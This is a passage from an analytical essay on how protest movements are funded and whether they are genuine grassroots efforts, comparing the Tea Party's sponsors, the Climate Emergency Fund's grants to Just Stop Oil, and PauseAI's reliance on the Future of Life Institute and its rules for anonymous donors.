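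The coalition included FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, two free-market groups that grew out of the same organization, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch had founded in the 1980s. The coalition built a website where anyone could plan a rally for April 15, the federal tax filing deadline, and supplied the main message of lower taxes and less spending. Fox News told viewers where the rallies would be and how to reach the organizers (Harvard Gazette, *Your grandparents’ Tea Party*, 2012). Rafail and McCarthy count more than 1,000 protests that day, and estimates of total attendance range from 440,000 to nearly a million.

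A little later, a Republican political action committee in California created Tea Party Express to run bus tours and raise money for candidates. Amy Kremer, who chaired it for several years, has since begun campaigning on AI with Humans First.

After the first wave of rallies, the national organizations kept up their websites but, with rare exceptions, gave local groups nothing else. They did not help the groups contact one another.

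### Skocpol and Williamson's fieldwork

Williamson and Theda Skocpol, a Harvard professor of government and sociology, attended Tea Party meetings and interviewed scores of members in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona. *Making Sense of the Tea Party*, which they published in October 2011, estimated that there were 850 to 1,000 local groups meeting regularly and about 200,000 committed activists. Most of the activists were white, middle-class, lifelong conservatives over 45.

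The *Washington Post* interviewed hundreds of the groups in 2010 and found that most were tiny and had no funds, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Tea Party Disparate and Powerful* (2010). Since the national organizations were not paying either, members must have covered most of the cost of halls and leaflets themselves.

Members and sponsors agreed that taxes and regulations on business were too high, but they disagreed about the welfare state. The sponsors wanted to privatize Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programs for the elderly. Most of the members Skocpol and Williamson interviewed were receiving Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits, and they thought they had earned them. They objected to programs for people who, in their view, had not worked, such as food stamps, Medicaid and college grants for poor students. Illegal immigration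 angered them most, in Massachusetts as much as in Arizona. They wanted the government to use drastic measures against it, a demand far removed from the sponsors' economic program.

Skocpol and Williamson openly oppose what the Tea Party wanted, and they warn in their brief that Republicans would "ram through" the movement's unpopular measures. Their finding that the members were sincere and did their own organizing is therefore more credible than it would be from a sympathizer.

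### The rainfall study

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to study the effect of the Tea Party rallies held on April 15, 2009. Comparing the size of rallies with later votes would tell us little about what the rallies achieved, because conservative counties both hold larger rallies and elect more Republicans. But people are less likely to attend a rally in the rain, and whether it rained in a given county that day was a matter of chance. The study compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain with 2,170 that did not, adjusting for how often it rains in each county in April and for region, population, demographics and past votes. The two groups of counties had voted much alike in 2006 and 2008.

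Rain cut attendance by about half, reducing the share of residents who protested by 0.082 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.16 percent. The economists then looked for other differences between wet and dry places up to the November 2010 midterm elections.

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organizers, 2010 | +0.0077% of residents | 0.058% |
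| Attendance at the April 2010 rallies | +0.065% of residents | 0.070% |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points | 12% |
| Republican votes for the House, 2010 | +1.04% of residents | 15% |
| Democratic votes for the House, 2010 | No clear difference | 13% |
| House members' conservative voting score, 2010 (0 to 100) | +3.2 to 4.3 points | About 40 |
| Democratic House members retiring before the election | +9.4 points | 4.7% |

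The American Conservative Union based its voting scores on 24 votes that year, so the difference in scores amounts to about one more conservative vote.

Dividing the difference in Republican votes (1.04) by the difference in attendance (0.082) gives between twelve and thirteen extra votes for each extra protester. Madestam and colleagues apply that figure to everyone who turned out and estimate that the rallies brought Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes in 2010. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that a cautious version would give a much smaller number.

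The per-protester figure is probably too high. It assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping people at home, but rain also makes a rally duller for those who come, and newspapers in wet areas ran 20 to 25 percent less coverage of the Tea Party that week. The comparison between wet and dry counties does not need this assumption, but its result for votes is less certain than its result for attendance. The economists repeated their analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected a rally in 2009. Only 1 percent of those days produced as large an apparent effect on attendance, but 9 percent produced as large an apparent effect on the Republican vote. The estimate for retirements is hard to take literally because it is twice the rate at which Democrats retired overall.

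The study measured turnout and not money, since the sponsors promoted the same date everywhere. But it helps explain how the sponsors achieved so much with so little money. Skocpol and Williamson found that the people who launched local groups had often first met at a rally. A date, a website and television publicity were enough to bring together people who would organize for free, so the sponsors did not have to hire organizers in hundreds of towns. This worked only because people were already discontented, which helps explain why the sponsors' attempts before the recession and Obama's election had failed.

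### The astroturf charge

On the day of the April rallies, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, told a television interviewer that the movement was "AstroTurf by some of the wealthiest people in America." That summer, Tea Party activists disrupted congressional town halls on health care, and White House press secretary Robert Gibbs made the same charge.

Activists answered that nobody had paid them, and some carried homemade signs saying so. They also argued among themselves about who was authentic, meaning who had been there first and who was too close to the Republican Party, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Starfish and the Tea Party, Part II*. Critics could point to FreedomWorks, whose chairman, Dick Armey, was a business lobbyist and a former Republican House majority leader. In 2010 he and the organization's president, Matt Kibbe, published a book subtitled *A Tea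 Party Manifesto*, although local groups had not chosen either man to speak for them.

There is little sign that the accusation damaged the movement. Local groups multiplied after it, and Republicans gained 63 House seats in November 2010. Pelosi had softened her line that February, saying she shared some of the Tea Partiers' views about special interests. Attendance figures are less useful because the sources conflict. *The Trajectory of the Tea Party Insurgency* (Rafail and McCarthy 2023) puts the April 2010 rallies at more than a million people, which would be a record, while the data in the rainfall study show less than half the 2009 attendance. The Tea Party did become unpopular, but Skocpol and Williamson report that the public disliked its tactics and goals, not its funding. The movement might still have grown faster without the accusation. It probably helped the Tea Party that many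 Americans knew someone who had gone to a rally.

### The four tests

The movement's sponsors, FreedomWorks, Americans for Prosperity and Tea Party Express, openly promoted their connection to it, but their own funders were harder to identify. Tea Party Express raised its money through a political action committee, so it had to report its donors, who included the actor Chuck Norris and the hedge fund investor Thomas Kempner. FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity were nonprofits and did not have to report theirs.

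The participants clearly held their views without being paid to. The answer is most mixed on who controlled the goals. Local groups chose their own activities, and the sponsors had no grants they could threaten to withdraw, so this was not movement capture. In Washington and on television, however, the sponsors' staff presented the Tea Party as a campaign for free markets and smaller government. Members who cared more about immigration and wanted to keep Medicare had no vote on who represented them. An outsider who correctly saw the members as genuine could therefore still misjudge what they wanted.

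The number of local groups was also in doubt. Tea Party Patriots, another national organization, may have exaggerated its count, but not wildly. It listed 2,300 local groups in 2010, while the *Washington Post* thought the true figure was closer to 1,400. Rafail and McCarthy, who searched websites and newspapers, later found more than 2,000 groups active in 2011 and 2012, about twice as many as Skocpol and Williamson had counted in 2011. Some of the difference may come from groups that had web pages but seldom met.

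Rafail and McCarthy conclude that the Tea Party began as astroturf and then "took on a grassroots life of its own." Skocpol calls its origins legitimately grassroots. They are partly describing different events, since no prominent sponsor backed the small protests of early February, while the coalition organized the ones at the end of the month. They also use the word "astroturf" differently. For Rafail and McCarthy, it means that elites manufactured the grievances. Even the April rallies fit Walker's definition badly, because the sponsors advertised their part in them.

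### What became of the groups, the money and the name

Activists came to think that protest did not work, and most groups turned to discussion meetings, book clubs and visiting speakers. Rafail and McCarthy (2023), in *Threat, Political Integration, and the Disappearance of Local Tea Party Groups*, traced 3,587 groups and found that fewer than 10 percent showed any sign of activity by the end of 2014. The decline coincided with the economic recovery, which removed one of the reasons for joining. Rafail and McCarthy also blame the movement's structure, in which thousands of groups had no ties to one another and no support from above. The sponsors' neglect left the groups independent, but also without support when enthusiasm faded. It is impossible to tell from this case whether paid staff would have kept the groups active or only kept their offices open.

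While they lasted, the local groups mattered in ways that the rallies did not. Rafail and McCarthy found that districts with more Tea Party protests had more challengers in Republican primaries, but the number of local groups predicted who won and the number of protests did not. This somewhat supports the view that organization gets results that disruption alone cannot, although these members were comfortable, educated voters and not the poor people Piven and Cloward had in mind.

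The national organizations gained mailing lists, press coverage and donations. Madestam and colleagues estimate that the 2009 rallies brought Tea Party Express alone between $840,000 and $1.54 million. It spent the money on elections. Nonprofit Quarterly lists about $1.7 million in spending for four Senate candidates in 2010: Scott Brown in Massachusetts, who won, and Joe Miller in Alaska, Sharron Angle in Nevada and Christine O'Donnell in Delaware, who all lost.

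Scholars disagree about who won in the longer run. Rafail and McCarthy think the movement failed, because the Republican Party under Donald Trump gave up on restraining spending and the surviving national groups became little more than fundraising operations. Skocpol (2024), reviewing their book *The Rise, Fall, and Influence of the Tea Party Insurgency*, replies that this judges the movement by its sponsors' goals. She argues that ordinary members cared more about immigration and beating moderate Republicans, and that they stopped needing to protest because they got much of what they wanted on both. She points to surveys in which Tea Party sympathizers approved of Trump more than other conservatives did. Rafail and McCarthy found that Trump got no more support in 2016 in places with more Tea Party activity. These findings can both be true, because the surveys measured individuals while Rafail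 and McCarthy compared places, but the surveys are the better guide to what members wanted.

On her reading, the sponsors spent years promoting a movement whose members then helped elect a president with little interest in cutting spending. In 2020 Jenny Beth Martin, the head of Tea Party Patriots, emailed her supporters that the government's pandemic relief plans were just the kind of thing that had started the movement. She asked what they thought of the plans, but she continued to support Trump.

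## The Climate Emergency Fund: donors who pay for disruptive protest

The Climate Emergency Fund, a charity in Los Angeles, spends most of its grant money on wages for people who organize climate protests, whereas the Tea Party's sponsors promoted rallies and left local groups to cover their own costs. The fund was the main early funder of Just Stop Oil, the British group whose supporters blocked motorways and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. Since 2022 it has supported only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly help others to use them, unlike most patrons of the civil rights movement, who preferred moderate groups.

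### Founders, donors and grants

After the 2018 Woolsey Fire in California, the filmmaker Rory Kennedy and the entrepreneur Trevor Neilson looked for a way to raise alarm about climate change. They took their idea to Aileen Getty, a granddaughter of the oil tycoon J. Paul Getty, and to Sarah Ezzy of Getty's foundation. The four founded the Climate Emergency Fund in 2019 with $600,000 from Getty, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, puts the figure at $500,000. Kennedy said the fund would "protect the funders" and check that the groups they supported stayed nonviolent.

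By October 2022 Getty had given more than $1 million. The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that Adam McKay, who directed the climate satire *Don't Look Up*, had joined the board and pledged $4 million. The fund now has 5,800 donors. It has no endowment, so it must raise the money it grants.

| Year | Raised | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.1 million | $5.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.8 million | $3.5 million |
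| 2024 | $5.6 million | $4.3 million |
| 2025 | $4.7 million | $4.1 million |

These totals come from the Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026), a brochure for prospective donors. The fund's *Annual Report 2023* puts that year's grants slightly higher, at $3.7 million. The fund gives away in a year only about what the Ford Foundation gave the National Urban League in 1970, even without adjusting for inflation.

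The recipients include Extinction Rebellion, which organized mass blockades in London in 2019, and Climate Defiance, whose members confront American politicians in public. They also include Rising Tide Australia, which sends kayaks into a coal port, and a group of Ugandan students who oppose an oil pipeline. Grants typically range from $25,000 to $85,000, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *Apply for a Grant* page. These sums are small for a foundation, but the fund often covers between 50 and 95 percent of a group's annual costs.

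Just Stop Oil received more than $1 million in start-up money. The fund supplied about 90 percent of the group's income in its first year and half in its second. Just Stop Oil spent about $6.3 million between its launch in April 2022 and July 2024, so other donors were soon providing much of its money.

### What the grants pay for

The Climate Emergency Fund is a 501(c)(3), and its grants may pay only for legal activities consistent with that status. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says grants can pay for recruitment, training, press support, education and art supplies, but "not protest itself," and that grantees must account for everything they spend. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Climate Emergency Fund* profile, the fund also does not fund lawsuits, land conservation or film projects, and it avoids organizations with large staffs.

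A grant that pays only for preparation can still support the protest itself, because a group whose training and salaries are covered can spend its other donations on whatever it likes. The fund tells donors that its support enabled Extinction Rebellion's New York chapter to disrupt the US Open tennis tournament and the Metropolitan Opera in 2023. The restriction protects the fund's tax status and its donors, whom the fund describes as "fully insulated from legal risk," but does less to limit what recipients do.

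A grant usually lets an all-volunteer group employ two or three activists full time to coordinate a much larger number of volunteers. The employees' pay often covers only living costs. The fund says that people who attend protests or take part in direct action do so as volunteers. If that is correct, the criticism that protesters are paid applies only to some of the organizers.

The fund did not require disruption at first. Getty regarded any gathering in the street as a form of protest, and Ezzy recalls that they also looked at groups of mothers worried about their children's future. In early 2022 the fund adopted its rule on disruptive tactics and began grading its grantees, partly by how much press coverage they generated. It reports that disruptive grantees had a median of 135 news stories, compared with 8 for the others. The difference partly reflects timing, because the comparison is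 between grants made before the rule, some of them during the pandemic, and grants made after it.

These rules could steer a movement toward spectacle instead of moderation, because a group that wants its grant renewed has a reason to plan stunts that make the news. But Just Stop Oil's tactics are better explained by the fund's choice of whom to support than by the group adapting to please the fund. The fund was building on the model of Insulate Britain, which had blocked motorways in 2021, so it paid for tactics that British activists had already chosen.

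Getty and Ezzy left the board in 2023. Getty told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that once the fund began to focus on particular kinds of activism, "it just didn't align with my values." She probably wasn't controlling climate protest through the fund, since she lost an argument about which protests it should support.

### The claim that Just Stop Oil was an oil-industry plant

On October 14, 2022, two Just Stop Oil supporters, Phoebe Plummer and Anna Holland, threw tomato soup over the glass covering Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery. A two-part TikTok video presenting the theory that oil companies had paid for the stunt to make climate activists look stupid soon drew hundreds of thousands of views. In *Double Check*, an article for the fact-checking organization Logically Facts, Marland (2022) traced the evidence for this theory. The video's maker thought the protest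 looked "cartoonish," pointed to the activists' links to oil firms, and noted that the group accepted cryptocurrency. On Twitter, people shared articles about Getty's wealth.

Getty had helped pay for the fund, and the fund had paid Just Stop Oil. But Getty had never worked in the oil industry, and Getty Oil had sold its reserves to Texaco in 1984. Marland traced no payment from a working oil company. Just Stop Oil had also spent that spring blockading oil terminals, which an oil company would be unlikely to sponsor.

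The fund and Getty both confirmed the funding and disputed only the alleged motive. The fund replied on social media that Getty had given more than a million dollars to activists, adding, "We don't tell them what to do." In *I fund climate activism*, published in the *Guardian* the following week, Getty (2022) acknowledged that her family had made its fortune from fossil fuels and said she was proud to support the fund. She wrote that she did not fund the groups directly or control which actions they took. Ezzy later confirmed that the fund had not known about the soup in advance.

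Marland asked whether a secret operation would leave its funding where anyone could find it with a 30-second search. That is a good answer to a charge of concealment but a weaker one to this charge, because a donor can be open about a gift and lie about the reason for it. The blockaded terminals are better evidence. Marland also introduced new errors, calling the fund Just Stop Oil's parent organization and saying that Getty Oil ended in a bankruptcy in 2013. The Jerusalem Post put the company's sale in the early 2000s. Getty's own statement that the family sold the company four decades ago fits the 1984 date.

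Openness did not end the accusation. Three days after the protest, *Just Stop Oil, tomato soup, and Aileen Getty* (Sawyer, 2022) described the theory as already dead. But social media users brought up Getty's money again in 2023, when Just Stop Oil supporters damaged Velázquez's *Rokeby Venus* in the same gallery. The funding was easy to find, since Sportskeeda noted that Just Stop Oil's website named the fund as its primary source of money. People were still repeating the theory after supporters sprayed orange powder on Stonehenge in 2024. Naming a donor gives suspicious people something to search for, and the accompanying explanation spreads less easily than the name.

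Other critics complained that the rest of the fund's money was hard to trace. According to whynow, a British magazine, the fund's top donors were the Marin Community Foundation, the Earthsense Foundation and the Schwab Charitable Fund. These are charities, not shell companies as the magazine called them. But the complaint was partly fair, because charities like Schwab's manage accounts from which individuals direct gifts, and those individuals don't have to appear in the recipient's records. Getty attracted the conspiracy theory because she was one of the few large donors whose name the public knew.

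### Public opinion after the motorway blockades

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil supporters repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,400 people before the campaign and again about two weeks later. They asked about Just Stop Oil, climate policy, and Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group.

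Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. This is a positive radical flank effect measured in opinions, whereas Haines's study of civil rights groups measured it in income. The researchers put the increase at 1.75 million people, but they applied the percentage-point rise to the whole British population, including children.

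The survey had no comparison group that missed the news about the blockades. The United Nations climate conference also took place that month, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and Just Stop Oil. Taking the first survey may have made people more likely to say they had heard of the group. Among people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies, a sign of polarization.

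James Ozden, one of the paper's four authors, was the director of Social Change Lab, a British research organization that the Climate Emergency Fund lists among its grantees. The results are still worth considering, since the scientific journal *Nature Sustainability* published them, but the connection is a reason to want a replication by people the fund does not support.

Other researchers found a limited backlash. Anthropocene (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists spray-painted property. They judged the disruptive activists less moral and supported them less, but their support for the wider climate movement did not fall.

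These results are compatible with Ostarek's, because people can dislike Just Stop Oil and still like Friends of the Earth. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 2,069 adults, reported by the University of Bristol, 68 percent disapproved of Just Stop Oil while 82 percent thought climate change important. Much of the disagreement over backlash arises because researchers ask about different things. For example, Patterson and Mann, in *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, asked whether people approved of tactics such as shutting down traffic, and few moderate groups would expect them to approve. The setting also matters, because participants in an experiment read a short description, while the British public learned about the blockades from newspapers. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, found that judgments of climate activism vary with media descriptions as well as tactics.

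*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined three years of British newspaper coverage and polling. Just Stop Oil got far more press mentions than Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, but only about 14 percent of the articles referred to oil and gas licenses, the subject of its one demand. In April 2022, 19 of 27 *Guardian* articles stated the demand clearly, but only 2 of 34 did in June 2023. The researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023 and found that 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted.

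Public support for banning new licenses fell in the summer of 2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Conservative voters were the ones who changed their minds, so Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip to the Conservative government's argument that new drilling would reduce dependence on Russia. They conclude that the protests had no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or licenses, but probably pushed licensing up the political agenda. They also say that surveys around real events provide very little evidence of a radical flank effect.

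Their findings also cast doubt on how the fund judges its grantees. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of its roughly 2,500 articles mentioning Just Stop Oil. If the fund counts press mentions regardless of tone, each of those articles raises the group's score.

### The Sunrise Movement and the return on a donation

The fund cites the Sunrise Movement, a youth group it did not found, as an American example of what donations to protest can achieve. Momentum, an organization that trains activists, helped Sunrise's founders prepare for a year before the launch. In 2018 Sunrise members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a Green New Deal, a program of public spending on clean energy and jobs. More than 300 local chapters followed, and every major Democratic candidate in the 2020 presidential race endorsed the idea. Sunrise spent about $37 million between 2018 and 2022, more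 in an average year than the Climate Emergency Fund has ever given to all its grantees combined.

Congress passed an infrastructure law in 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, with a combined $416 billion for climate and energy. The fund assumes that Sunrise deserves 20 percent of the credit, which would mean each dollar Sunrise spent produced $2,249 in government investment. The fund calls 20 percent very conservative but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. If Sunrise deserved 2 percent, the return would be $225 per dollar.

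The fund calculates Just Stop Oil's results in the same way. In 2023 the Labour Party confirmed a pledge to stop licensing new oil and gas fields, and it won power in 2024. The fund assumes that the policy will keep four billion barrels in the ground and that Just Stop Oil deserves a tenth of the credit, which works out to 27.3 tons of carbon dioxide avoided for every dollar the group spent. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out any oil that other countries would sell to Britain instead. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

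Such estimates interest charity evaluators because protest looks cheap. The fund cites a 2021 analysis by Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, estimating that a dollar spent on protest could cut emissions by six tons. The fund also contrasts its own figure for Just Stop Oil with an estimate by Founders Pledge, another evaluator, of 0.1 to 1 ton per dollar for the Clean Air Task Force, a conventional advocacy group.

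A donor deciding whether to give now needs to estimate the effect of an additional donation, not the average return on past spending. The first donations to Sunrise paid for organizers who could recruit hundreds of chapters. Once a group has those chapters and a budget of millions, another $100,000 probably changes much less, and it may only pay for staff the group would have kept anyway. A fast-growing group is also at risk if its donors lose interest, because it still has staff to pay after the grants end.

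The fund specializes in the first gifts to new groups. It helped launch the A22 Network, an international alliance of campaigns like Just Stop Oil, and says the network no longer depends on it. Varshini Prakash, who co-founded Sunrise, now helps lead the fund's Climate Resistance Incubator, which coaches the founding teams of new climate groups.

### Prison sentences, and the fund in 2026

Donors to the fund run no legal risk, but the activists do. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Plummer and Holland received 27 and 20 months for throwing the soup, according to the University of Bristol's *Why climate activists keep targeting art galleries*. Money for living expenses hardly explains why anyone would accept that risk. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 percent of respondents wanted prison for nonviolent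 disruption such as blocking a road, but in a 2024 poll that named Just Stop Oil, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it was ending its protests because the Labour government had adopted its demand. It held what it meant to be its last major protest that April. Then Andy Burnham became prime minister and raised the possibility of more drilling in the North Sea. On September 2, 2026, about 60 supporters blocked the road outside Parliament during his first question session, according to Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months*. They now want Britain to stop extracting oil and gas altogether. The possibility of more drilling also casts doubt on the fund's figure of 27.3 tons, which assumes the ban will last.

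Later that month a judge in Oxford gave suspended sentences to two supporters who had sprayed a university building orange in 2023. Just Stop Oil (2026) reported that he had indicated beforehand that he could suspend the sentences if they pleaded guilty. The group's website invites supporters to donate an hour's wage each month.

The Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the fund spent about half a million dollars more than it took in, and that its assets fell from $2.6 million to $1.4 million. Philip Eubanks, its new executive director, still wants to expand. One of the fund's two priorities for 2026 is opposing data centers that run on fossil fuels, and it expects this opposition to start "the next mass climate movement."

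The fund's donors have become harder to identify. The number of anonymous gifts rose by 5,000 percent in 2025, although the fund does not say how many there were before. It attributes the increase to political hostility toward climate activism.

On December 4, 2026, the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* accused the fund of secretly paying radical protesters abroad. Its article, *Fund Backed by Hollywood Stars Like Jane Fonda, Barbra Streisand* (Catenacci, 2026), cited a tax filing that the fund had released by accident. The filing listed 19 foreign groups that had received a total of $964,200 in 2025, nearly a quarter of the year's grants. The law did not require the fund to publish the list, and the fund's annual report had already named some foreign recipients, though not the amounts. Publishing every name and amount would have made the charge of secrecy hard to sustain, but it could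 also have endangered some recipients, such as the Ugandan students, who already face repression at home.

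## PauseAI: volunteers, one large grant-maker and anonymous donors

In 2026 PauseAI's British branch, like the Climate Emergency Fund, turned to anonymous donors. PauseAI UK was running out of money and decided to accept large gifts without publicly naming the donors, although the wider PauseAI network publishes a list of its donors and how much they gave. PauseAI UK published its rules for vetting the anonymous donors. It was unusually frank in them about what could go wrong, but the rules give outsiders little they can check.

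### Three organizations with one name

Joep Meindertsma started the PauseAI campaign in 2023. PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation at the center of the network, dates from February 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, it has charitable tax status and an unpaid board of three, chaired by Meindertsma. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked in deep learning for about ten years. More than fifteen national groups belong to the network. PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, was a division of PauseAI Global until recently but is now a separate legal entity and has to raise its own money. PauseAI US, a San Francisco nonprofit that Holly Elmore founded and runs, is fully independent and works with the others only informally.

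The network wants a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review of the British chapter's work, describes an international agency that would decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. The chapter thinks governments could enforce this because the AI chip supply chain is so centralized. It leaves drafting treaties to research organizations and also campaigns for smaller measures, such as a British law making AI developers liable for harm.

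PauseAI Global controls this message fairly tightly. Chapters may add to its mission statement and public positions but not contradict them, and it can withdraw their license to use the name. Until December 2025 a leadership team of about twenty people shaped the network's direction. A small paid executive team has replaced it, and senior volunteers now advise through a council. Volunteers can't vote the board out, because a Dutch foundation by law has no members. This shift to paid staff is the kind of professionalization sociologists described in the 1970s and 1980s, although there is no sign that a donor asked for it. PauseAI's leaders say they wanted to keep the message consistent as the network grew.

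### Volunteers, stipends and staff

Volunteers do most of the local work. In Australia, a math teacher with no political connections began writing to politicians in early 2025 and now meets some of them. Another volunteer spent about six hours on a first email. A politician's aide then told the volunteer that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and sends experienced volunteers to first meetings. German volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff.

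Chapters also use Activoice, a tool that lets a supporter send a politician a personalized email in under a minute. In the network's first coordinated campaign, supporters sent thousands of emails in fourteen countries. Senator Bentsen might have called this generated mail, but it is not astroturf, because the senders are real constituents and PauseAI is open about supplying the tool. The emails are still weak evidence of commitment, because Activoice spares senders most of the work of finding out whom to contact and thinking about what to say. PauseAI's leaders argue that this work is why politicians take mass mail seriously.

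PauseAI UK reported that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026, and called it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. It said half of them came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does, so PauseAI's own turnout was about 150.

Some volunteers receive a small stipend. In December 2025 PauseAI appealed for €21,000 to pay at least ten of them €175 a month throughout 2026, and other donors promised to match the gifts. PauseAI says the money allows someone who could otherwise spare only a few hours on weekends to lead a chapter. At about €40 a week, the stipend is too small to live on and is unlikely to be why anyone takes up the cause.

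The paid leaders' histories are better evidence of belief than the size of anyone's stipend. Fournes worked full time for PauseAI for two years without pay, and Miller volunteered for two and a half years before taking a salary. Both held their views before they were paid, so PauseAI does well on the test of whether participants would believe in the cause without pay.

### The largest donor's share

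PauseAI's donation page refers readers to a list of donors and amounts. According to one secondary summary of that list, donors have given about €715,000 since 2023, including €422,961 (about 59 percent) from the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

The total of €715,000, or roughly $800,000, is hard to reconcile with what PauseAI's leaders have said. They wrote in June 2026 that the organization had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. Unspent money could explain some of the difference, but they also wrote that their funds would run out in October. If PauseAI had received only $600,000, the institute's share would be about four-fifths. PauseAI Global promised an annual report within six months of the end of its first financial year, which ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025. That report should give a firmer figure.

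Without the institute's 2025 money, PauseAI would have raised about €292,000 from 2023 to 2025, or a little under €100,000 a year. Its leaders say they need $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and hold two training conferences. With $1 million a year, they would hire a fundraising director, among others, so that PauseAI would be "never again one grant away from closing." If the institute withdrew and nobody replaced it, PauseAI Global would probably lose most of its paid staff. Local volunteers could carry on, as the Tea Party's did, and the French chapter already supports itself.

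PauseAI UK has already lost its main funder. The chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global had paid for all of it but could continue only until the end of June 2026. The chapter published an appeal and reported shortly before the deadline that it had raised about £5,000, enough to run for eighteen days.

The institute's support looks more like selection than capture, because PauseAI had adopted the idea of a pause from the institute's open letter well before the money came in 2025. PauseAI would have more reason to worry if the institute changed its mind about a pause. A director who needed to replace 59 percent of past income would find it hard to refuse a request to soften the group's demand, and that pressure would exist even if the institute never made the request.

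The institute also depends on donors. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page names Elon Musk, who paid for its first grant program and has since founded an AI company, and the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, who gave it a large unconditional gift in 2021. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported total assets of $5.7 million at the end of 2025, including $2.9 million in cash, in its audited accounts. Those figures leave out its related organizations, so they are a poor guide to how long it could keep supporting protest groups.

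The Future of Life Institute has also awarded a grant to PauseAI US. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) entry, published in May, records $200,000 for public awareness and community engagement that should emphasize the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them ..." A funder could change what a group stands for by prescribing its message, but Elmore was already campaigning for this one, and applicants often write such summaries themselves.

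Elmore has said that PauseAI US has many funders and is in a healthier position than charities that rely on one or two. Public records can't confirm this. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings, lists only one grant, of $100,000 in 2024, from Manifold for Charity, which runs a website where donors choose projects to fund. Such filings appear late and leave out gifts from individuals.

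### PauseAI UK's rules on anonymous gifts

In setting out PauseAI UK's policy, Miller distinguished donors who are unknown only to the public from donors whom the chapter can't identify either. He requires every large donor to tell the chapter who they are, because it might otherwise accept money from someone under sanctions or from an AI company. Total anonymity could keep staff from doing favors for a donor, but outsiders would have to take the staff's word that they didn't know who the donor was.

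He listed several kinds of donor who might have a hidden reason to fund his campaign. An AI company could want regulations that keep out competitors, and an investor in one company could want protests aimed at another. Someone betting against AI shares would gain if the campaign lowered share prices, and a shareholder might gain from warnings that made the technology sound powerful. A foreign government could want stricter rules in Britain to help its own industry, although PauseAI UK asks for an international pause.

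Miller also gave innocent reasons for secrecy. Employees of AI companies fear retaliation at work. Some donors support political candidates too, and worry that the companies' super PACs would attack those candidates. Others want privacy, or don't want more charities asking them for money.

| Size of gift | What PauseAI UK asks |
|---|---|
| Over £1,000 | Name, email address and country of residence, which it uses to check for sanctions, political office and notoriety |
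| Over £10,000 | Also nationality, the name on the paying account, where the money came from, whether the donor acts for anyone else or for a foreign power, whether the donor will remain solvent, and any major financial interest in AI |

Miller set the lower threshold because a donor could avoid the upper one by dividing a large gift into small ones. A donor can still do this by keeping each gift below £1,000. Eleven gifts of £950 come to £10,450, and the policy requires no questions about any of them, although an attentive treasurer might notice the pattern.

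A stake in AI companies doesn't disqualify a donor, and holdings in broad index funds don't have to be declared. If a donor has a large stake, the board must make sure the gift is unrestricted, and must return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. The board approves donors before the chapter accepts their money. At the time of the policy, the board consisted of Miller, Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock. All four were long-standing PauseAI members, and only Miller had ever been on its payroll.

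The policy treats donor advisers, who recommend causes to wealthy people, like donors. An adviser with enough clients can usually get any recommendation funded. A company could therefore try to influence PauseAI UK through an adviser without giving any money itself.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read the rules and look up the board members. Miller suggests coming to an event and talking to the people there. That is a good way to find out whether the volunteers are sincere, but they may know no more than the visitor about who pays the staff.

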